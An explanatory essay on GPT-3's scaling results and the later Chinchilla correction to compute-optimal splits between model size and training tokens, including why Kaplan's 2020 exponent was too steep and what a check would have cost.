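Gwern wrongly predicted that OpenAI's rivals would be too set in their ways to try to catch up before it was too late. They did bet on scale, but only after seeing GPT-3's results. Gwern had also asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and the essay now gives the answer "Roughly, yes" in an editor's note from October 2025. Gwern's essay pointed out that nobody had announced a dense model larger than Turing-NLG in the 152 days after GPT-3, but five months is a short time to plan, train and publish such a model. By March 2022 DeepMind had trained one with 280 billion parameters,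 which Chinchilla outperformed.

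## What GPT-3 tested

Unlike OpenAI, the rivals who followed it after May 2020 could start with measurements from a language model with 175 billion parameters. They could also compare that model with seven smaller ones that Brown and colleagues had trained in nearly the same way.

### Eight models and one amount of text

The eight models range from 125 million parameters, in 12 layers of width 768, to 175 billion, in 96 layers of width 12,288. They use almost the same design as GPT-2, but attention in every other layer covers only part of the earlier text. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens. The learning rate rose briefly, decayed to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion tokens and then stayed there. Training the largest model took 3,640 PF-days of compute, 1,400 times as much as the smallest.

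OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text and did not try other amounts at any size, so differences between the models mostly reflect their size. But tokens per parameter fell from 2,400 for the smallest model to 1.7 for the largest.

The comparison with GPT-2 is less controlled because the training text changed too. About 60% of the new mixture came from Common Crawl, which OpenAI cut from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, using a classifier that favoured pages resembling WebText, GPT-2's training text. The rest came from an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages.

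### Did the loss follow the trend?

The compute law that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January gives this loss for GPT-3's budget:

$$L=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{3{,}640}\right)^{0.050}\approx 1.76 \text{ nats per token.}$$

Brown and colleagues fitted a new trend to the learning curves of their own models and six extra-small ones. For the same budget it gives

$$L=2.57\times 3{,}640^{-0.048}\approx 1.73 \text{ nats per token.}$$

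The two values differ by less than 2%. But the January law applies to very small batches, and a run at the critical batch size needs twice the compute, which raises the prediction to 1.83. The loss was at least as low as either prediction. The largest model in the January study used about 14 PF-days in a standard run, and the new trend gives 2.26 nats at that compute. Loss therefore fell by about another half a nat over a range where nobody had measured it before. Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from a power law.

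The close match in the level of the loss is partly luck. The January law describes loss on WebText2, while the GPT-3 trend describes loss on held-out text from the new mixture, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. GPT-3 also had a context of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, which makes prediction easier. The slopes are a better comparison because a constant difference in difficulty hardly affects them. From 1 to 3,640 PF-days, the January law predicts a 34% fall in loss, and the GPT-3 trend shows a 33% fall.

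Penn Treebank was the only standard test text that allowed a direct comparison with GPT-2. It is older than the modern internet, but OpenAI had to drop the Wikipedia tests and the One Billion Word benchmark because much of their text was in GPT-3's training data. Perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 35.8 with GPT-2 to 20.5 with GPT-3. Loss therefore fell from 3.58 to 3.02 nats per word, or 16%. The January parameter law predicts a 30% drop if parameters are the only limit. The compute law predicts a drop of between 16% and 26%, depending on how many "tens" of PF-days GPT-2 took. The result is at the bottom of that range, but it is hard to say why because the two models were trained on different text.

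GPT-3 could not test the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found between their scaling laws, because it used less than the 10,000 PF-days of training compute at which they expected the trend to fail.

### Scores by model size

OpenAI tested every model zero-shot, one-shot (with a single worked example in the prompt) and few-shot. The table shows few-shot scores from Brown and colleagues, in percent. In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In ANLI, it must decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

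| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| WinoGrande (guessing: 50) | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 |
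| French to English (BLEU) | 5.0 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| ANLI, hardest round (guessing: 33) | 35.0 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| WiC (guessing: 50) | 49.8 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Arithmetic improved most abruptly. Part of the jump comes from the choice of model sizes, because the largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, while every earlier step was less than threefold. A model with 50 billion parameters might have scored in between. But the improvement was steep even over a smaller step, with accuracy on two-digit addition rising from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size. GPT-3 still got only 9% of five-digit additions right.

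Trivia, translation and WinoGrande improved much more steadily. The 55.3% for WiC in the table came from a development set of 638 questions, and GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the official test. OpenAI tried several ways of wording the task, but none worked well. On ANLI, the smaller models showed no clear trend, and the largest did slightly better. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that this might be because it processes text only from left to right.

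Larger models generally gained more from worked examples. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22% and raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%. GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with fifty. But the 13-billion-parameter model did better at two-digit addition with one example (73%) than with fifty (56%).

It is unclear whether an example teaches GPT-3 a new task or just indicates which familiar task the user wants. The ability to translate must come mostly from training. Removing inserted symbols is more likely to have been learned from the prompt, because GPT-3 managed it only 8% of the time without examples and the task is unlikely to occur in ordinary text.

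### Test questions in the training text

A bug in how OpenAI's filter handled long documents, such as books, left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, so Brown and colleagues checked the results afterwards. For most tests, they flagged any question that shared a sequence of 8 to 13 words with the training text, then scored GPT-3 again on the remaining questions.

In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half the questions were flagged for overlapping with the training text, but removing those questions barely changed most scores. On LAMBADA, 43% of the passages were flagged, and accuracy was 86.0% on the rest, compared with 86.4% on the full set. No WinoGrande questions were flagged. For three reading tests, more than 90% were flagged, but in every case the team inspected, the training text contained only the passage and not the question with its answer.

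Two results were more doubtful, and OpenAI marked both with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test about everyday objects, GPT-3's score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas, and GPT-3's score fell from 88.6% to 86.2% without the flagged ones.

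The team searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was calculating. A search for matching words can't find a paraphrased question, and the unflagged questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. Still, copying is a poor explanation for gains this large on so many tests.

### What had been predicted

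Kaplan and colleagues published the central prediction four months before the GPT-3 paper. They expected larger models to perform better than existing ones, as measured by loss, and to learn more from the same amount of text. Their formula was precise enough that a test could have shown it to be wrong. The GPT-3 paper also credits Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant model would keep improving, but it doesn't date that prediction and was published after the result was known.

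Written predictions about task performance gave at most the direction of change, not its size. In 2019, OpenAI hypothesised that performance would improve with more compute and data. In early 2020, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer at Google reported results that suggested larger models would answer more factual questions from memory. Both predictions were right. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues predicted the opposite in April 2020. They pointed to the small gain on LAMBADA between NVIDIA's largest model and Microsoft's, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat Microsoft's zero-shot score on LAMBADA by eight points.

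Anyone could have forecast GPT-3's LAMBADA score from published results. Extending NVIDIA's and Microsoft's figures gives 73% to 79%, and GPT-3 scored 76.2%. Its accuracy on factual questions was much harder to forecast. A log-linear trend through GPT-2's results implies that a model of GPT-3's size would correctly answer about 10% of the questions in Google's Natural Questions set, while a power law implies about 90%. GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly zero-shot and 29.9% with 64 examples. The log-linear trend was closer, but GPT-3's score with examples was about three times as high as that trend implied.

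Before GPT-3, WinoGrande scores had barely changed with model size. GPT-3 scored 70.2% zero-shot, compared with 54.8% for GPT-2. Size does not explain all of that gain, since the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, scored 58.7%. On COPA, the cause-and-effect test, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 66%, while the best plain model in the earlier GPT-2 tests had scored 53%. The new training text and different ways of scoring answers probably both helped.

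How much large models gained from examples was a discovery, as was the jump in arithmetic. The GPT-3 paper calls it "plausible" that few-shot ability would improve as strongly as loss, but this hypothesis appears in the same paper as the result. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several were optimistic that the trend would continue well beyond GPT-3.

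### The same curves for images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues showed that the method worked beyond text. They trained transformers on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems. In every case the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L(x)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here x is the model size or the compute, and x₀ and α are fitted separately for each kind of data. The constant L∞ estimates the entropy of the data, and the other term is the loss that a better model could still remove. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters had reduced that term to nearly zero.

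These results made it less likely that the smooth curves for text were specific to language. They also gave some support to the claim that scale brings useful abilities. When the team fine-tuned its image models to classify photographs, the error rate kept falling smoothly with size even as the original loss levelled off. Larger models can therefore improve in ways that matter to users even when the loss curve looks almost flat.

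But the paper appeared five months after GPT-3, so it could not have justified that model to outsiders beforehand. It was also a weak check on OpenAI's methods, because largely the same team had used the same kind of network. The best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate in every domain. This made the January rule for dividing a compute budget look well established, but an error in how the team compared models would have produced the same agreement.

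### What GPT-3 left open

GPT-3 beat its smaller versions, but it was never compared with a different model trained with the same compute. By the January rule, all eight models had trained on too much text, at 300 billion tokens each. Under that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters should train on about 47 billion tokens, and one with 175 billion parameters on about 120 billion. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post that tried to forecast the scores of GPT-3's successors, called 300 billion tokens "inefficiently much data" for this reason. It therefore fitted scores to loss instead of model size, and used the January laws to estimate the loss of larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla later showed that GPT-3 had trained on too little text for its size.

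It was also uncertain whether anyone could build a product on few-shot prompts. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. A customer with thousands of labelled examples would often have done better by fine-tuning a smaller model.

GPT-3 was more attractive for tasks without labelled data, especially writing. OpenAI asked about 80 people per model to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. An article that readers can't identify as machine-written may still be false, and Brown and colleagues listed factual errors among the signs that a machine had written an article. GPT-3's longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves,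 and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

Running the model was expensive and inconvenient too. Each token of a prompt takes about two operations per parameter, so a full prompt of 2,048 tokens takes 7×10¹⁴ operations. At the speed NVIDIA had measured in training, one V100 would need 24 seconds for this, which would cost roughly one to two cents at one to three dollars per GPU-hour. Some customers would pay that for a good answer, but few-shot prompts raise the cost because every request has to include the examples. Brown and colleagues suggested distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a large one, but nobody had tried it at this scale.

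They did not expect size alone to solve these problems. In the paper, they warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and suggested supplementing it with learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images.

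## The 2022 correction to how compute should be divided

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared larger models with smaller ones that used the same compute to process more text, which OpenAI had never done for GPT-3. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate from these runs how the best model size grows with compute, then tested the estimate with one large run.

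### Three estimates of the best size

For the first estimate, the team trained models in a range of sizes, four times each. The longest of the four runs used 16 times as many tokens as the shortest, and each run had its own learning-rate schedule. The team then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute, and fitted a power law to the sizes of those models.

The second, more direct method was to fix nine compute budgets, from 0.07 to 35 PF-days, and train models of many sizes at each one. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones got too few tokens. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and tracked how its lowest point moved as the budget grew. They repeated this on another collection of web text and on computer code, and got exponents for model size of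 0.50 and 0.53, respectively.

For the third estimate, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the final results. The table compares the three estimates with the rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Parameters at 10× the compute | Tokens at 10× the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
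| Lowest points of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Equal-compute valleys | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| January 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |

The gap between the two recommendations widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, the best model size is 32 times larger if the exponent is 0.50 and 155 times larger if it is 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedules in the 2020 study.

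### Deriving the optimum

The loss formula has nearly the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the floor, and the other two terms are the extra losses from limited size and limited data. A budget C fixes the number of tokens at D = C/(6N), so the loss depends only on N:

$$L(N)=E+AN^{-\alpha}+B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

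Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition for the best size:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, making the model 1% larger removes exactly as much loss as the matching 1% cut in tokens adds. Solving for N and D gives

$$N_{\text{opt}}=G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

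If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, so more of any extra compute should go to data.

DeepMind's fit had α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, but it contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in one of DeepMind's charts. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

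$$L(N,D)=1.817+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2{,}085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The corrected exponent for model size is 0.51, in line with the other two methods. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The early stop also explains why the team had reported an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original fit implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, and the corrected one implies about 20. The best ratio for very large runs is still uncertain, since at 10²⁶ operations or more the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

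### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind already had a large model for comparison, Gopher, from 2021. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 6,700 PF-days of compute, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. The three estimates put the best model size for that budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has as many layers as Gopher but half the width, and its training text came from the same collection in slightly different proportions.

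The table shows accuracy in percent. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench is a varied set of tasks, and DeepMind used 62 of them.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
| BIG-bench | 65.1 | 54.4 | |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| WinoGrande, zero-shot | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
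| PIQA, zero-shot | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. Its MMLU average also exceeded the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. The improvement in loss looks much smaller. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 7.75 to 7.16, a drop in loss of 0.08 nats per word.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer, kept a more precise copy of the parameters and changed how it split text into tokens. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the more precise copy together clearly improved the loss, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from them. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which made it more likely that its training data included some of the test material.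 Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of how compute is divided. With a budget of 12 PF-days, the team trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and one with 2.8 billion, the size the team's own first method recommended. Both models had the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

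### The 300-billion-token habit

After GPT-3, developers built larger models but hardly changed the amount of training text. The last column of the table shows the compute each model used divided by the least compute that would reach the same loss, as calculated from the corrected formula.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used ÷ least needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
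| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 |

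For Gopher's budget, the 2020 rule gives about 480 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, so DeepMind had already trained a smaller model on more text than the rule recommended. The other four developers did the same. GPT-3's training setup seems to have influenced these developers at least as much as the rule did, and copying that setup became more wasteful as budgets grew.

### GPT-3's budget divided three ways

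The table divides GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days in three ways: by the 2020 rule, as OpenAI did, and at 20 tokens per parameter. For the 2020 rule, $C_{\min}$ is half the budget, which is its value when training at the critical batch size. The rule's rounded constants give a run that uses about 10% less than the full budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is the square root of 3.14×10²³/120. The losses come from the corrected formula and apply to DeepMind's text, so they are not comparable with the losses OpenAI reported.

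| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 rule | 310 billion | 150 billion | 0.5 | 2.04 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 | 1.99 |

The difference of 0.02 nats between GPT-3 and the best split matters because, at this scale, even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. In the corrected formula, GPT-3's loss is 0.191 nats above the floor, with 0.059 from limited size and 0.132 from limited data. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute divides that total almost evenly, with 0.098 from size and 0.093 from data. It has 41 billion parameters and is trained on 780 billion tokens, which takes 1.9×10²³ operations. GPT-3 used 3.14×10²³, or 1.6 times as much.

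With DeepMind's original constants, OpenAI used 2.4 times the necessary compute, or 3.0 times with the rounded values printed in the paper. If the run cost $5 million, as Gwern estimated, OpenAI wasted about $2 million according to the corrected fit and about $3 million according to the original one. If OpenAI had followed its own rule exactly, it would have used about three times the necessary compute according to the corrected fit.

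Two other studies estimated how much compute the 2020 rule requires compared with DeepMind's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates 1.75 times as much for models of GPT-2's scale and 4 times as much for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 3.7 times as much at 2023 compute levels, but caution that it is often unclear which rule developers followed.

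All these numbers depend on the loss formula, which has known weaknesses. Barkeshli and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods predicted held-out results from DeepMind's runs better than the formula did. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the formula's errors are largest for models with very many or very few tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had very few. They attribute this to the formula's assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently, although that assumption holds fairly well for DeepMind's own measurements. The 1.6 is therefore a rough estimate, and a true value of 2 or more would not be surprising.

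Because of the poor split, GPT-3 also needs more than four times as much compute per token to run as the 41-billion-parameter model would.

### What changed and what did not

The correction meant that large models needed much more training text. By DeepMind's first method, a model with 175 billion parameters should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes 12 times GPT-3's compute. A model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens. Parameter counts became a poor guide to how good a model was, and collecting enough good text became as important as building larger networks.

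The claim that loss falls predictably with compute survived. With the best split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as

$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\approx C^{-0.18},$$

so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, tested this kind of forecast with seven models trained at about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted a curve to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the loss of their 13-billion-parameter model came within 0.5% of the prediction. Because data now grew faster, the new split also largely removed the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found between their laws.

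The error was small compared with the growth in compute. By the corrected fit, a model with a good balance of size and training data would have needed about 2,200 PF-days to match GPT-3, which used 3,640. GPT-2 had used tens of PF-days, so OpenAI still got most of the benefit of scaling up.

### Why developers now use more than 20 tokens per parameter

The 20-to-1 ratio has held up well as an answer to DeepMind's question. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes listed in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the networks' dimensions, but correcting them barely changed the ratio. Dey and colleagues, using a different collection of text, also found a ratio of about 20 to be best. However, Videau and colleagues fitted two newer sets of training runs and found that as compute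 grows, the best ratio falls in one set and rises in the other.

Most developers have since used well over 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 29 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023, 214 for the Llama 3 model of the same size in 2024, and 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B later that year. Meta's largest model of 2024, with 405 billion parameters, was closer to DeepMind's ratio, at 39.

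The main reason is that DeepMind minimised only the compute used in training, while a company with many users also needs compute to run the model. Under the corrected formula, a model with 20 billion parameters could match GPT-3's loss if it trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, or 103 per parameter. Training it would take 29% more compute than training the optimal 41-billion-parameter model, but generating each token would take half as much. After about 1.3 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute overall.

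In practice, the penalty for such overtraining is mild. In the tests by Dey and colleagues, Pythia, an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.72 nats after training on about 107 tokens per parameter. Their own 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter with almost the same compute, reached 1.70. Pythia's loss was only 1% higher, with less than half as many parameters.

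Newer designs also make the ratio of training tokens to parameters harder to define. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the compute needed to train and run the model depends on the parameters each token uses, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 22 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, but 400 per active parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in openly released models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025.

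## Whether the allocation error could have been found in 2020

In January 2020, OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. DeepMind corrected the exponent to about 0.50 in March 2022, and researchers took another two years to work out why the two exponents differed. Their experiments also show roughly how much compute OpenAI would have needed to find the error before it trained GPT-3.

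### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every run, with the learning rate decaying over 131 billion tokens, and took the loss for smaller amounts of text from partway through those runs. At those points the learning rate was still close to its peak, so the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. In DeepMind's tests, performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

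DeepMind's second reason was that OpenAI had used smaller models. Many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. When DeepMind fitted separate lines to the low, middle and high parts of its compute range, the slopes differed, so an extrapolation from very small models would go wrong.

Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a learning-rate schedule poorly matched to the length of training raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data.

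### Removing the errors one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first imitated OpenAI's experiment, then changed one thing at a time. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and found the best size at each of 12 compute budgets of up to 0.3 PF-days. They did this on two collections of web text: OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's training data, and RefinedWeb, which comes from Common Crawl. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate without decay.

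| Change | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's method) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and Adam | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

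The output layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues listed its operations in their table but left them out of the total. The omission hardly matters for GPT-2, where the output layer adds only about 5%. But in a two-layer network of width 128, one of the small models in their study, the output layer takes 16 times as many operations as all the parameters they counted. Small models therefore appeared to need far less compute than they did. This made the estimated best model size too small at low compute budgets, so the best size seemed to grow too steeply as compute increased.

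The warmup had a similar effect. OpenAI raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 updates, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. At the smallest compute budgets, training a model of sensible size would have used up the compute before the warmup ended, so a smaller model trained on more text did better. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warmup of one token per parameter.

Matching the decay to each run was DeepMind's proposed remedy. It doubled the cost of the experiment and lowered the exponent by only 0.03.

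The last change was to the batch size. At half a million tokens per batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues instead used about 41,000 tokens per batch for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest, and adjusted the learning rate to match. With small batches, Adam also had to average the squared gradients over more updates. After these changes, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.50, even though the learning rate never decayed. Extrapolating the trend to Chinchilla's budget gave a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

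The starting value of 0.86 corresponds to the 0.88 that OpenAI measured before correcting for batch size. OpenAI calculated that correction, which lowered the exponent to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the uncounted output layer, they got 0.72. Those two errors therefore explain nearly all the difference between the published rule and DeepMind's.

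DeepMind was partly right if the learning-rate "schedule" includes the warmup, although its evidence concerned only the decay. Matching the decay to the length of training is still worthwhile because it lowers the loss, and the reduction grows with compute.

### Why small models gave a steeper slope

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion with very little training. In a typical family of transformers, the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. The main parameters then grow as the cube of the width, while the vocabulary parameters grow only in proportion to it. If N is OpenAI's count, which leaves out the vocabulary, the total is

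$$N_{\text{total}} = N + \omega N^{1/3}.$$

For DeepMind's models, ω is about 47,500. The two terms are equal at N = ω^1.5, or about 10 million parameters, so below that size OpenAI's count left out more than half of the model's parameters.

Pearce and Song put this expression into DeepMind's loss formula and worked out how the best N grows with compute when neither counts the vocabulary. The result is no longer a power law. With the corrected constants, its slope falls from about 0.85 at 10 million parameters to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at 1.5 billion. They then simulated 20 models covering OpenAI's range of sizes and fitted a single straight line, as OpenAI had done. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. Because the slope falls with model size, this error alone should have made it lower for OpenAI's largest models than for its small ones.

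They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the vocabulary parameters gave 0.74. Switching from OpenAI's kind of schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although DeepMind's explanation implied it should fall.

In 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues got much the same result from two-layer transformers that saw only 100 tokens of context. When they counted all the parameters, size and data grew at nearly equal rates. When they left out the vocabulary parameters, the size exponent was 0.74. They did not need to change the schedule to get this result, though they thought it might matter more in deeper models. Their fits are rough, since the size and data exponents without the vocabulary parameters add up to 1.13 instead of 1.

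The two teams disagree about how much of the error came from counting and how much from the warmup. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song and tested the warmup separately. Both teams found that the decay mattered little.

### What a check would have cost

The dollar figures in the table assume GPT-3's price of about $1,400 per PF-day.

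| Work | Compute (PF-days) | Share of GPT-3's compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment by Porian and colleagues, fixed schedule | 1.8 | 0.05% | $2,500 |
| One experiment with decay matched to each run | 3.5 | 0.10% | $4,800 |
| Their tuning sweep of 642 runs | 2.4 | 0.06% | $3,300 |
| Everything they ran for the paper | 35 | 1% | $49,000 |
| Six runs at DeepMind's largest test budget | 208 | 6% | $290,000 |
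| Seven smaller versions of GPT-3 | 516 | 14% | $700,000 |

Small models tend to use GPUs inefficiently, so a price estimate based on GPT-3 could be too low. But Porian and colleagues logged 22,300 GPU-hours for the whole project, which would cost between $22,000 and $67,000 at one to three dollars an hour. With hindsight, they could have done the tuning sweep with models of up to 57 million parameters, using 0.17 PF-days of compute.

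OpenAI could have made the first correction without training any new models. It already had the learning curves and could have added the output layer's compute in a spreadsheet.

The smaller versions of GPT-3 took almost 300 times as much compute as one of these experiments, but comparing them couldn't expose the error because OpenAI trained them all on 300 billion tokens. Training a few of them on different amounts of text would have tested the rule on GPT-3's own data.

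The corrected loss formula implies that OpenAI wasted about $2 million of GPT-3's estimated $5 million cost. A $49,000 investigation would have been worth its computing cost if it had one chance in forty of preventing that waste. This comparison leaves out the researchers' time, which may have been the scarcer resource.

### Warnings in print by January 2020

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, June 2019) gave the clearest warning. Komatsuzaki, working at the Georgia Institute of Technology with a single GPU, argued that developers should collect enough text that a model trains on it only once, and should choose the model size to suit the length of training. The paper recommended about five tokens per parameter.

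It came from the learning curves of three transformers with 18 million, 45 million and 128 million parameters. Komatsuzaki plotted the curves against compute and looked for the points where a larger model overtook a smaller one:

| Models compared | Tokens per parameter, smaller model | Tokens per parameter, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million and 45 million | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| 45 million and 128 million | 12.9 | 1.5 |

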